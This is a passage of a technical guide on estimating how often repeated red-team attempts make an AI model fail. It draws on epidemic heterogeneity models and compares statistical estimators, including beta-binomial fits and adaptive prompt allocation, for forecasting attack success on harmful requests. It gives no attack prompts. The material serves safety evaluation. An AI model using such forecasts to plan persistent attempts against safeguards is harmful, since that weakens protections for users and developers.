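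Tkachenko and colleagues used data from the epidemic itself to try to measure the effect of variation between people. They wrote the reproduction number as R0 × S^λ and called λ the immunity factor. It equals 1 + v if infectiousness is unrelated to susceptibility, and 1 if everyone is the same. They estimated λ from how the reproduction number fell as people caught the disease during the first wave. Their estimate for New York City was 4.5, or 4.1 after they allowed for changes in how much people moved around. Their estimate from US state data was 5.3. With an R0 of 3, a λ of 4 puts the threshold at 24%, not far above Gomes and colleagues' early range.

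But Tkachenko and colleagues concluded that most of this effect would not last. People who happen to be going out a lot in a given week are more likely to catch the disease and to spread it a few days later. The first wave leaves many of them immune, which slows the epidemic sharply. In the following months, other people become more sociable and take their place. Only lasting differences between people provide long-term protection. The researchers estimated λ at about 2 for these differences, which puts the threshold at 42%.

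By early June 2020, 23% to 30% of New York's residents had caught the disease, according to antibody surveys and an estimate from deaths. Tkachenko and colleagues calculated that the short-term effect had cut the reproduction number to 24% to 33% of its initial value, while the lasting effect alone would cut it only to between 50% and 58%. With an R0 of 3, the reproduction number would be at most 1 in the summer, even without restrictions, but would later rise to at least 1.5.

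The estimate of 2 is less direct than the estimate of 4 to 5. It relies on studies of social contacts, which suggest a v of about 1 for lasting differences, and assumes that short-term variation is much stronger. Tkachenko and colleagues argued more convincingly against very high values of v. Some of the evidence for such high values came from superspreading, where a few cases cause most new infections. But a person can become a superspreader by attending one party, without being unusually sociable for the rest of the year. If all the variation in superspreading data were lasting and also applied to susceptibility, λ would be between 7 and 20.

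The final version of Gomes and colleagues' paper estimates much less variation than the first. They fitted their models to daily deaths in England and Scotland up to February 2021 and found coefficients of variation of 1.1 to 1.5, depending on whether people in the model differed in contacts or in susceptibility. These correspond to a λ of 3.2 to 3.5 and thresholds of 25 to 29%. A model without variation fitted the deaths much worse and gave thresholds of 63 to 66%.

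They also rejected the argument about short-term variation, because they got similar results from the first wave alone and from both waves together. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first-wave result depended on what they assumed about people's behaviour after the lockdown. Assuming that contacts stayed at lockdown levels until July gave a threshold of about 34%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 57%. Assuming that contacts returned to normal over four months gave about 15%. The estimate from both waves lies between these two figures, but many other estimates would too.

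Their evidence from contact diaries has a similar weakness. In a Belgian survey, people recorded their contacts on one weekday and one weekend day. The coefficient of variation was 1.4 on one day and 1.6 on the other. It was 1.1 when each person's two days were averaged, and Gomes and colleagues treat this as the variation that persists. But the average would still have a coefficient of about 1.06 if people's contacts on the two days were unrelated and both days were equally busy. The value of 1.1 is therefore little evidence that the differences last from one day to the next, let alone for months.

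### What the later waves showed

New York and Chicago both had second waves in late autumn 2020, before vaccines or more transmissible variants could have affected them. The share of New Yorkers infected had already passed the 10 to 20% herd immunity threshold that Gomes and colleagues first estimated. New York's second wave therefore shows that a population can pass the lowest proposed thresholds and still have another wave. It doesn't tell us how much people vary, because colder weather may have raised the reproduction number and, with it, the threshold.

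In *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves, plateaus*, Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues built a model in which each person's social activity drifts up and down around a personal average. They fitted it to deaths in the US Midwest up to mid-November 2020, and it predicted the winter peak well. A standard model without any variation predicted a peak almost three times too high and about a month late. In the South, the actual peak was between the two predictions. These results are good evidence that the standard model needs correcting. They are weaker evidence that the relevant variation was short-term, because the researchers didn't run the same test on a model with only lasting differences between people.

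The later waves in England were also evidence against ignoring variation. For the period after restrictions ended, Gomes and colleagues' models with variation predicted waves about a tenth the size of those from the model without it, and actual deaths were much closer to the smaller predictions. To match the deaths exactly, the researchers had to assume that transmission rose to 23–41% above its original level, which is plausible given the new variants.

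Those variants also raised the threshold, which Gomes and colleagues put at 25 to 27% in England for the original virus, 30 to 33% for the alpha variant and 36 to 40% for delta. They estimated that about 25% of people had caught the disease by November 2021, just before the arrival of the omicron variant, which they left out of the analysis. Someone who expected the epidemic to end at 25% would have been wrong even if the estimate of variation was exactly right.

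A red team doesn't need a threshold, but it can overcorrect in the same way. If it mistakes temporary variation for lasting differences between prompts, it will forecast too few future failures. Suppose every prompt in the fictional model drew a new failure probability from Beta(0.2, 1.8) each day. Ten attempts per prompt on a single day would still produce failures on about 34% of prompts, and the gamma correction would still forecast 58% for 100 attempts. But if the red team spread 100 attempts per prompt evenly over ten days, only 0.66^10 of the prompts, or 1.6%, would have no failures, so F(100) would be 98%.

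Repeating prompts on different days would show whether failure probabilities last or change daily. If they last, two attempts at the same prompt both fail 4% of the time, whether they are minutes or weeks apart. If they change daily, both attempts still fail 4% of the time when made on the same day, but only 1% of the time when made on different days.

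## How can failures at many attempts be predicted from a small sample?

The gamma correction needs the mean and variance of the hazards, but a red team has only a count of failures for each prompt. Several methods estimate F(k) from those counts. They differ in how much they assume about the mixing distribution, and the method that assumes the least can't forecast.

### Counting, up to the number of attempts made

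If the model failed r times in n attempts on a prompt, the combinatorial estimator puts the chance of at least one failure in k attempts at

1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no failure. For a prompt with one failure in ten attempts, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five are clean, so the estimate for k = 5 is 50%. Averaging these estimates over all the prompts gives F(5).

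The estimate is right on average because, for a prompt with failure probability p, every group of five attempts has the same probability, (1−p)^5, of containing no failures. For k = 10 there is only one group, so the estimate of F(10) is the share of prompts that failed at least once. For the fictional model with failure probabilities drawn from Beta(0.2, 1.8), that share is 34% on average, with a standard error of 4.7 points if the team tests 100 random prompts.

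The combinatorial estimator can't be used for k = 11, because there are no groups of 11 attempts to count. For smaller k, there is little reason to use another estimator. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, compared the combinatorial estimator with a fitted mixing distribution on three collections of mathematics and science questions, using two measures of repeated success. The combinatorial estimator was more accurate in all six comparisons when k was no larger than the number of attempts made.

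### A straight line through the logarithms

The power law that many models roughly follow, −ln F(k) = c × k^(−s), suggests a simple way to go further. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(−ln F(k)) = ln c − s × ln k,

which is a straight line in ln k. The red team estimates F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(n) with the combinatorial formula, calculates ln(−ln F(k)) for each, fits a line by least squares and reads off its value at the k it cares about.

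Suppose the team tests enough prompts to know F(1) to F(10) exactly for the fictional model. The line then gives forecasts of 60% for F(100) and 79% for F(1,000), but the true values are 57% and 73%. These forecasts are too high because −ln F(k) falls faster over the first ten attempts than later.

One objection from Kazdan and colleagues is that a power law usually holds only for large k, so a line fitted to small values of k may reflect a term that soon becomes negligible as k grows. Some sets of prompts don't follow a power law at all.

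They also object to least squares itself, which works best when the points are independent and equally noisy. Here the points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts. For a single prompt with some failures and some non-failures, the estimate at one value of k determines all the others, so ten points carry no more information than one. The noise also varies a lot with k. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, ten attempts estimate its one-attempt failure probability with a standard error of 9.5 points and its ten-attempt probability with a standard error of 48 points.

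The objections are sound, but Kazdan and colleagues' tests may make the method look worse than it is. They write the regression with a single logarithm, as a line relating ln F(k) to ln k, and that line can exceed 100%. For the fictional model, it passes 100% at about 70 attempts and reaches 119% at 100 attempts. They report that the regression often predicted rates above 100%, which the version with two logarithms can't do.

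### Sorting prompts into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the prompts instead of a line to the averages. Many prompts have an observed failure frequency of exactly zero, although their true failure probability probably lies somewhere between zero and 1/n. The researchers therefore divided the range of probabilities into bins, with everything too small to measure in the lowest one. The red team counts how many prompts have observed frequencies in each bin, then finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. The fitted distribution only has to put the right number of prompts in the lowest bin, so it doesn't matter where in that bin each prompt with no observed failures belongs.

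Their version of the Beta distribution has a third parameter for the highest possible failure probability, which they set slightly above the highest observed failure frequency. In simulations with a known power-law exponent, using 64 or 128 prompts and at least 100 attempts per prompt, the binned fit recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the straight-line fit's relative error. The straight-line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to be as accurate.

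But a prompt's observed frequency can fall in a different bin from its true failure probability. After ten attempts on each of the fictional model's 100 prompts, the bin below 10% holds the 66 clean prompts, but about 73 prompts have true probabilities that low. Kazdan and colleagues found the opposite error in a simulation. They drew 10,000 failure probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts at each, and the fitted curve gave too much weight to tiny probabilities. On real data, forecasts from the binned fit were consistently too low at large k. They also found that the third parameter didn't improve predictions.

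### The beta-binomial likelihood

The bins are unnecessary if the red team works out how likely each count is under a given mixing distribution. For a prompt with failure probability p, the chance of r failures in n attempts is C(n, r) × p^r × (1−p)^(n−r). Averaging this over a Beta(a, b) distribution raises the exponents in the Beta density by r and n−r, which gives the beta-binomial formula

P(r failures in n attempts) = C(n, r) × B(a+r, b+n−r) / B(a, b).

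For Beta(0.2, 1.8) and ten attempts, it gives the familiar 66% for no failures, 12% for one and 7% for two.

In practice, the red team doesn't know a and b and has to find them:

1. Record the number of failures r_i and attempts n_i for each prompt.
2. For a trial pair of values a and b, add up ln B(a+r_i, b+n_i−r_i) − ln B(a, b) over all the prompts. This is the log-likelihood, apart from a constant.
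3. Have a standard optimiser search for the pair with the highest total.
4. Forecast F(k) as 1 − B(a, b+k)/B(a, b).

A rough starting point for the search is easy to calculate by hand when every prompt has the same number of attempts. Let m be the pooled rate and q the average over prompts of r(r−1)/(n(n−1)), which estimates how often two attempts on the same prompt both fail. The correlation ρ between attempts is then (q − m²)/(m(1−m)), and a + b is 1/ρ − 1. With m = 0.10 and q = 0.04, ρ is 1/3, so a + b is 2 and a is m times that, or 0.2.

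A prompt with no failures adds the logarithm of U(n) to the total, so clean prompts give a higher total for distributions that predict many of them. Beta(0.2, 1.8) and Beta(20, 180) have the same mean, but a prompt has a 66% chance of being clean after ten attempts under the first and a 36% chance under the second. The results for the 66 clean prompts are therefore more than 10^17 times as likely under Beta(0.2, 1.8).

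Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed frequencies by maximum likelihood fails for clean prompts, because the log-likelihood contains the logarithm of each frequency, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The team has to drop those prompts or replace their zeros with an arbitrary small number. Choosing a and b to match the mean and variance of the frequencies avoids logarithms, but the variance includes random variation from making only ten attempts per prompt, so it is 0.036 rather than the true 0.03. The resulting Beta(0.15, 1.35) forecasts 50% for F(100) instead of 57%. Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of this two-stage approach, and add that it can't properly weigh prompts with different numbers of attempts. The beta-binomial formula accounts for those differences by using a separate n_i for each prompt.

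The team can also use the fitted distribution to predict how many of the prompts that have not yet failed will fail later. For the fictional model, each of these prompts has a 35% chance of failing at least once in its next 90 attempts, so the team can expect about 23 of the 66 to fail by the hundredth attempt. With the 34 that have already failed, the expected total is about 57.

### How precise the fit can be

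Feng et al. and Tironi et al. both derive margins of error from how sharply the likelihood peaks. For the fictional model with 100 prompts and ten attempts on each, their formulas give a standard error of about 0.05 for *a* and 7 percentage points for F(100). The 95% interval for F(100) is wide, from roughly 43% to 71%, even though the red team correctly assumed a Beta distribution.

Testing 400 prompts instead of 100 would halve that standard error. Even unlimited attempts on the original 100 prompts would only halve it, because those prompts are a limited sample of the mixing distribution.

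Simulations by Feng and colleagues also favour many prompts with a moderate number of attempts. With a true distribution of Beta(0.4, 4) and 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated a most precisely with ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. The advantage was smaller on real harmful requests. With 800 attempts in total, the average forecasting error was 3.0 points for 80 requests tried ten times each, 3.5 for 40 requests tried 20 times and 3.4 for 159 requests tried five times. (Their table labels this total as about 8,000, but the numbers of requests and attempts multiply to about 800.)

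### Anchoring the forecast to the observed share

Feng and colleagues' preferred method takes only a from the beta-binomial fit. For a Beta distribution, U(k) is roughly a constant times k^(−a) when k is large. Dividing U(N) by U(n) removes the constant, so U(N) is approximately U(n) × (n/N)^a. Their anchored estimator is therefore

F(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/N)^a,

where n is the number of attempts made on each prompt, N is the number to forecast and F(n) is the share of prompts that have already failed. For the fictional model, F(10) is 34%. If the team knows that a is 0.2, the forecast for F(100) is 1 − 0.66 × 0.1^0.2, or 58%, against a true value of 57%.

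Most of the remaining error comes from using the power law at k = 10, where it isn't yet accurate. Feng and colleagues correct for this by adding b + (a−1)/2 to the number of attempts. In the example this replaces 10 and 100 with 11.4 and 101.4, and the forecast then matches the true value to a tenth of a point.

The table compares the methods on the fictional model, assuming the red team makes ten attempts per prompt and uses enough prompts to eliminate sampling error.

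| Method | F(100) | F(1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 57% | 73% |
| Combinatorial | no forecast | no forecast |
| Straight line, one logarithm | 119% | 395% |
| Straight line, two logarithms | 60% | 79% |
| Beta matched to observed frequencies | 50% | 65% |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 57% | 73% |
| Anchored, without the correction | 58% | 74% |

The beta-binomial row is exact only because the example uses a Beta distribution. With real data, the anchored estimator starts from the observed F(n), so a poor fit can distort only the forecast beyond n. In Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the anchored estimator usually beat both the full beta-binomial forecast and the straight line.

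Putting the upper and lower limits for a into the anchored estimator's formula gives a simple margin of error. For the fictional model with 100 prompts, a lies between about 0.10 and 0.30, so the forecast for F(100) lies between 48% and 67%. This interval is narrower than the one from the full likelihood because it treats the observed F(10) as exact. A red team that wants to generalise to other prompts should use the wider, full-likelihood interval.

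The same formula can be turned round to ask how many attempts it takes to reach a target share t:

N ≈ n × ((1 − F(n)) / (1 − t))^(1/a).

Feng and colleagues tested this on three combinations of attack, model and judge, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take for the model to fail on 95% of requests. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The largest true number was less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made.

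Longer extrapolations are much less reliable because the error in a goes into an exponent. The fictional model fails on 90% of prompts after about 143,000 attempts per prompt. With ten attempts, the formula gives 125,000 if a = 0.2, but 19,000 if a = 0.25, which is one standard error higher. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when a is small, although they describe a small a as a sign that it grows quickly.

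### How the forecasts performed on real data

Feng and colleagues' forecast of F(1,000) from 100 attempts per request is the most relevant test for a red team. Across the same 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the anchored estimator's average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for plug-in extrapolation.

These are the figures in the abstract, and they match the averages of the 12 rows in the results table. The introduction gives 1.25 points for the anchored estimator, which doesn't match the table. Elsewhere, the text gives 1.8 and 9.4 points for what appears to be the same setting. The anchored estimator is far more accurate whichever figures are used.

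The average also includes five of the 12 combinations where forecasting was easy, because the model failed on more than 98% of requests within 1,000 attempts and any method that forecasts close to 100% does well. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for the anchored estimator and 17.2 points for the plug-in estimator.

The largest error was 6 percentage points, for the random text changes used against GPT-4.1-mini with the stricter judge. The forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%, so the predicted share of requests still without a failure was about 1.5 times the true share. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but haven't explained it. Underestimating failures is the more dangerous mistake for a developer, so it is better to treat forecasts from this method as slightly optimistic.

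Much smaller samples also worked when the forecast did not extend as far. With ten attempts per request, the forecast of F(50) was 93.1% for one combination, against a true value of 93.3%, and 98.2% for another, against 96.4%. Using fewer requests raised the average error modestly, from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the beta-binomial forecast on stored sets of 10,000 attempts per item, covering programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. In their main comparison, they forecast F(k) for k up to 1,000 from 10,000 attempts in total, or between 50 and 100 per item. They also tried smaller totals. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the true values across models and datasets. For some models, the beta-binomial mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods, so the typical error was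 less than a third as large.

However, this comparison changed both the forecasting method and how attempts were divided among items. The beta-binomial forecasts used an adaptive rule for choosing which item to try next, while the straight line and the binned fit used equal numbers of attempts per item. Kazdan and colleagues say that, on the real data, they couldn't easily separate the effect of the rule from that of the forecasting method.

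Tironi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they applied both methods to the same attempts. They fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to results from 104 pairings of models and benchmarks, with 80 recorded attempts per question. One measure was the average of F(1) through F(60), where the event is a correct answer. With ten attempts per question, the average error on this measure was 2.9 points for the fitted mixture and 5.1 for the plug-in. The plug-in was more accurate from about 40 attempts per question, so the mixture helps mostly when extrapolating far beyond the sampled number of attempts.

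Having more questions helped more than using a more complicated distribution. The fitted mixture was most accurate on a benchmark of 3,600 science questions, where the selection rule chose a single Beta distribution in every fit with five attempts per question. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide and contained the value calculated from all 80 attempts for all 20 models on all three measures. Full coverage was easier to achieve because the intervals allow for a different draw of questions, while the 80 attempts covered the same 30.

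Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, checked beta-binomial forecasts on four of the public sets with 10,000 attempts per problem. They removed ordinary sampling noise by calculating the average result of a test with 16 or 64 attempts per problem. For three sets, the forecast share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range, so the forecasts of F(1,000) were again too low.

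For the fourth set, the forecast share of unsolved problems was more than 85 times too small. The model solved 126 of the 127 problems in more than 20% of attempts, but the last in only 13 of 10,000. A Beta distribution that fits the 126 easy problems gives almost no probability to a problem as hard as the last one. The error in F(1,000) is tiny because the hard problem makes up less than 1% of the list and has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A red team could ignore this error when estimating F(1,000), but would get the wrong answer if it used the forecast to judge whether any prompts resist the attack.

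The method has also worked outside the group that proposed it. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) predicted how often ten model configurations would solve mathematics problems within a limit on answer length. They first used each problem's text to predict the chance of solving it in one attempt. With a limit of 512 tokens, treating those predictions as exact gave an average 90.1% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. Adding a Beta distribution around each prediction lowered this to 52.1%, compared with a measured 51.4%. The same step also corrected the average of the predictions, so the improvement isn't all due to the Beta distribution. The test didn't go beyond ten attempts.

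### Spending more attempts on resistant prompts

Since F(k) at large k depends mostly on the prompts that rarely fail, Kazdan and colleagues propose spending more attempts on them. Before each attempt, their rule chooses a prompt as follows:

1. Find the prompts with the fewest failures so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
3. If several are left, pick one at random.

The red team therefore sets a prompt aside after its first failure and returns to it only when every other prompt has also failed once.

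Their mathematical argument for the rule concerns the plug-in estimator. If the team knew each prompt's failure probability p and had a very large budget, the most precise plug-in estimate of F(k) would come from allocating attempts in proportion to the square root of p(1−p)^(2k−1). This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for F(100), most attempts should go to prompts that fail about once in 200 attempts, and almost none to prompts that fail 10% of the time. Prompts that fail once in 100,000 attempts should also get few, because they will almost certainly not fail in 100 attempts. The rule can't distinguish these from prompts that fail once in 200 attempts, so it gives them more attempts than the formula does. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that concentrating on resistant prompts also makes the beta-binomial forecast more precise.

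In their simulations, the rule helped most when there were many easy prompts and a few very resistant ones. When most prompts are resistant, as with the fictional model, the rule has few attempts to redirect. With 1,000 attempts and 100 prompts, it gives the clean prompts about 13 attempts each, compared with ten under an even split.

The choice of likelihood can matter more than the choice of prompts. In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues drew 64 failure probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and forecast F(1,000) from 256 attempts. When every prompt got the same number of attempts, the root mean squared error was about 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the beta-binomial. The adaptive rule reduced these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. The true F(1,000) was about 99.9%, so this was an easy case for any method that didn't overestimate the number of resistant prompts.

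### What adaptive choices do to the estimates

Choosing prompts by their past results distorts simple averages. Under this rule, the red team abandons each prompt after its first failure, so it sees only about 37 failures in 1,000 attempts on the fictional model. The pooled rate is 3.7%, although the average failure probability is 10%. Averaging the failure frequencies of all prompts instead gives about 17%, which is too high because a prompt that fails on its first attempt is never retried and keeps a frequency of 100%.

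The beta-binomial likelihood doesn't have this problem. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of choosing each prompt, given the results so far, and the probabilities of each result, given the prompt's p. The choices depend only on results already in the record, so their probabilities don't contain a or b and can't change which a and b make the record most likely.

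If a team stops testing a prompt at its first failure, the probability that this happens on the fourth attempt is (1−p)³ × p. If the team had planned four attempts, the probability of exactly one failure would be 4 × (1−p)³ × p, because the failure could have come at any of the four. The factor of 4 is the same for every p, so both designs give the same estimates of a and b. The team can still measure F(13) by counting, as long as it runs every prompt until the prompt fails or reaches 13 attempts.

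This argument requires the choice of how many attempts to give each prompt to depend only on recorded results. If a red-teamer gives a prompt extra attempts because the refusals sounded hesitant, and the record contains only passes and failures, the choice carries information about p that the likelihood leaves out. The argument also requires each prompt's failure probability to stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier attempts.

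Kazdan and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the forecast under their rule converges to the forecast from a Beta distribution fitted to the true failure probabilities. That forecast may still differ from the true F(k) if the probabilities don't follow a Beta distribution. Singh and Singh recommend testing the allocation rule and the forecast together under other plausible distributions, because extra attempts on resistant prompts can't by themselves make up for assuming the wrong distribution.

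## What can a small number of attempts per prompt never reveal?

Suppose a red team tries each prompt once, and 10% of the attempts fail. Every prompt could fail 10% of the time, or 10% of the prompts could always fail and the rest never. In both cases a fresh prompt has a 10% chance of failing on its only attempt, so testing more prompts this way can't distinguish them. But F(100), the chance that a fresh prompt fails at least once in 100 attempts, is 99.997% in the first case and 10% in the second.

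A second attempt on each prompt would separate these two cases, because in the second case both attempts would always agree. Two attempts still couldn't separate some other pairs of cases, and some pairs would remain inseparable even with ten or a hundred attempts.

### What n attempts measure

For a prompt with failure probability p, the binomial chance of r failures in n attempts is a polynomial in p with no power higher than p^n. With two attempts, for example, the chance of exactly one failure is 2p − 2p². The expected share of prompts with exactly one failure is therefore twice the average of p minus twice the average of p².

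The results therefore depend on the mixing distribution only through its first n moments, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. If two mixing distributions share these moments, any given set of results has the same probability under both. More prompts give more precise estimates of these n moments but no information about the next moment. Knowing the first n moments is equivalent to knowing U(1) to U(n).

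Economists have the same problem when they study discrimination. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, analysed experiments that send fictitious résumés to real job openings. The number of résumés sent to each job determines which moments of the distribution of callback rates a researcher can recover. *Measuring segregation on small units* treats the chance that a workplace hires someone from a minority group in the same way, and calculates a range for each measure of segregation instead of a single value.

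Two attempts per prompt can't distinguish between the following two sets of prompts. In the first set, half of the prompts never fail and half fail 20% of the time. In the second, 80% of the prompts fail 5% of the time and 20% fail 30% of the time. Two attempts can't separate them because the average of p is 0.10 and the average of p² is 0.02 in both. But F(100), the expected share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 attempts, is 50% for the first set and 99.5% for the second. The Beta distribution with the same two averages, Beta(0.8, 7.2), gives 89%, which is wrong for both.

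Three attempts per prompt are enough if the team knows that there are only two kinds of prompt. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains why by counting unknowns. With m kinds of prompt, the team must estimate m failure probabilities and m − 1 free shares, a total of 2m − 1 unknowns, but n attempts give only n independent frequencies. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 proof that 2m − 1 attempts are necessary and sufficient, so ten attempts could identify up to five kinds of prompt.

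Two cases that can be separated in principle can still take many prompts to separate. All three attempts fail on 0.40% of prompts in the first set and 0.55% in the second. Even an ideal test would need roughly 4,000 prompts to separate the two sets by two standard errors.

### Bounds for the fictional model

Suppose a red team tests the fictional model with so many prompts, ten times each, that sampling error disappears, but records only U(10) = 0.66. Let x be a prompt's chance of producing no failures in ten attempts. The average of x across prompts is 0.66, and a prompt's chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts is x^10.

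Since x lies between 0 and 1, x^10 is never larger than x, so U(100) is at most 0.66. It equals 0.66 if 34% of the prompts always fail and the others never do. By Jensen's inequality, the average of x^10 is at least 0.66^10, or 0.016, which it equals if every prompt fails about 4% of the time. F(100) therefore lies between 34% and 98%.

The full counts rule out both extremes. About 12% of the fictional model's prompts fail exactly once in ten attempts, which can't happen if every prompt either always fails or never fails. About 15% fail three or more times, far more than would if every prompt failed 4% of the time.

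The exact range comes from solving a linear program. The team divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a fine grid and treats the share of prompts at each grid point as an unknown. The shares must add up to 1 and reproduce the ten known moments. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values of F(k) that such shares allow.

| Known exactly | F(20) | F(100) | F(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of one attempt per prompt | 10% to 88% | 10% to above 99.99% | 10% to above 99.99% |
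| Results of two attempts per prompt | 25% to 76% | 25% to 99.9% | 25% to above 99.99% |
| Results of ten attempts per prompt | 41.8% | 52% to 66% | 52% to 99.9% |
| Distribution is Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 41.8% | 57% | 73% |

With perfect knowledge of ten attempts, the team could forecast F(20) to within a tenth of a point without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The range of possible values is 14 points wide for F(100) and 48 points wide for F(1,000).

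The low end of the last two ranges comes from a set in which 48% of prompts never fail and the rest fail at least 5% of the time. The high end comes from a set in which 64% of prompts fail 0.6% of the time and the rest fail at least 12% of the time. On average, a test of 100 prompts from either set would again find 66 with no failures, 12 with one and 7 with two.

These ranges hold for unlimited prompts. With 100 prompts, the team can estimate the ten moments only roughly, so many more distributions fit its results.

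### Closing the gap by assumption

A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so its first two moments determine all the later ones, including those that ten attempts can't measure. The beta-binomial fit therefore gives a single forecast for F(1,000). *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes assuming a Beta distribution, or a limited number of types, as a common way to make the answer unique.

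A red team can partly check the assumption, because fitting the Beta leaves the third to tenth moments unused. If the fitted Beta predicts 12 prompts with one failure and the team sees 30, the Beta is wrong. A good match is weaker evidence, since the two extreme sets of prompts in the last section would match just as well.

The assumption also fails in practice. A single Beta distribution fit the data acceptably for only nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

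A mixture of several Betas can fit more shapes than one Beta can. Tironi and colleagues choose the number of Betas with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and few parameters. A mixture of H Betas has 3H − 1 parameters, so their largest mixture, with four Betas, has 11. Ten attempts per prompt supply only ten numbers, too few to determine 11 parameters. Even with few enough parameters, a mixture's forecast for large k still depends on the assumption that failure probabilities near zero follow a Beta curve.

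### Prompts that never fail

A prompt that fails once in a million attempts has a 99.999% chance of showing no failures in ten. Even a team that made ten attempts on each of 1,000 such prompts would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, which is the same result it would get if the prompts could never fail.

For a single prompt, ten attempts without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out probabilities above one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure. No number of attempts can show that the probability is exactly zero.

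Perhaps few prompts have a failure probability of exactly zero. When a system samples from all possible tokens, every text has some tiny chance of appearing. But many systems discard the least likely tokens or block some outputs with a filter, which can make a failure impossible. A developer can sometimes tell that a failure is impossible from how the system works, but not from a handful of attempts.

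The difference between prompts that never fail and prompts that rarely fail hardly affects forecasts for small numbers of attempts. Suppose nobody knows whether half of the prompts on a list never fail or each fail once in a million attempts on average. F(1,000) is only 0.05 percentage points higher in the second case, but F(100,000) is 5 points higher and F(1,000,000) is 32 points higher.

More attempts on each prompt narrow the uncertainty slowly. In the fictional model, every prompt can fail. But even if the team tested unlimited prompts, the results of ten attempts on each would be compatible with up to 48% of them never failing. That upper limit falls to 20% with 100 attempts per prompt and 8% with 1,000. So after 100 attempts per prompt, the team could conclude only that F(k) eventually levels off between 80% and 100%.

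Like the gamma correction, the Beta distribution assumes that no prompt has a failure probability of exactly zero, so its forecast of F(k) always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption, requiring every probability to be above 0 and below 1. They also acknowledge that even 10,000 attempts per item can't measure probabilities below about one in 10,000, which limits how far they could test their forecasts.

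### A term that appears late

Resistant prompts can also mislead a team when all of them do fail eventually. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which the share of clean prompts is the sum of two power laws,

U(k) = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B, but α is larger than β. The first term is larger at the start and shrinks faster, so the second eventually dominates. A team that stops too early fits its curve to the first term.

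For example, suppose 90% of the prompts in a list have failure probabilities drawn from Beta(1, 9) and the other 10% have theirs drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.9). Both groups have a mean failure probability of 10%, so their pooled rates are the same. For large k, the share of prompts with no failures in k attempts shrinks in proportion to 1/k in the first group and 1/k^0.1 in the second.

| Attempts k | Clean prompts from the first group | Clean prompts from the second group |
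|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.6% of the list | 7.4% of the list |
| 100 | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.7% |

The second group makes up 15% of the clean prompts after ten attempts and 85% after 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts removes only 31% of the clean prompts, though it would remove about 90% if the whole list belonged to the first group.

Most of this problem doesn't show up in F(k), which is already 95% at 1,000 attempts and 96% at 10,000. But the team would be badly wrong about how many prompts still resist the attack and how many more attempts it would take to see failures on them.

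### Recovering the distribution without assuming its shape

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1960s. If a student answers n test questions, the score is a noisy measure of the student's true chance of answering correctly. Lord (1967), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing*, wanted to estimate the distribution of those chances across students. One use he listed was predicting scores on a longer version of the same test, which is close to predicting F(k) from a few attempts.

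Lord showed that scores on an n-question test determine only the first n moments of the distribution of students' true scores, even with infinitely many students. He had previously assumed a Beta distribution with two extra parameters for its lowest and highest possible values. This assumption worked well on many tests, but not when the estimated limits fell below 0 or above 1.

Lord then assumed that the distribution was smooth, instead of assuming that it was a Beta. Two distributions with the same first n moments also have the same best-fitting polynomial of degree n. Tests usually have more than 15 questions, and a polynomial of that degree can follow most smooth curves closely. Two smooth distributions close to the same polynomial must be close to each other, so he expected the remaining uncertainty to be negligible for most purposes.

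That argument is much weaker for red teams. Ten attempts give a polynomial of lower degree, but the shape of the distribution is a bigger problem. The density of Beta(0.2, 1.8) rises without limit as p approaches zero, and no polynomial can match it there. The prompts with p near zero are also the ones that determine F(k) for large k.

Lord also found that fitting the observed scores exactly gives useless results. He tried it with more than 3,000 students who took a 15-question test. The scores formed a fairly smooth curve, but the estimated distribution of the students' true chances of answering correctly swung so widely that the scores would have been invisible on the same scale. The exact fit had turned small random errors in the score frequencies into huge errors in the estimated distribution.

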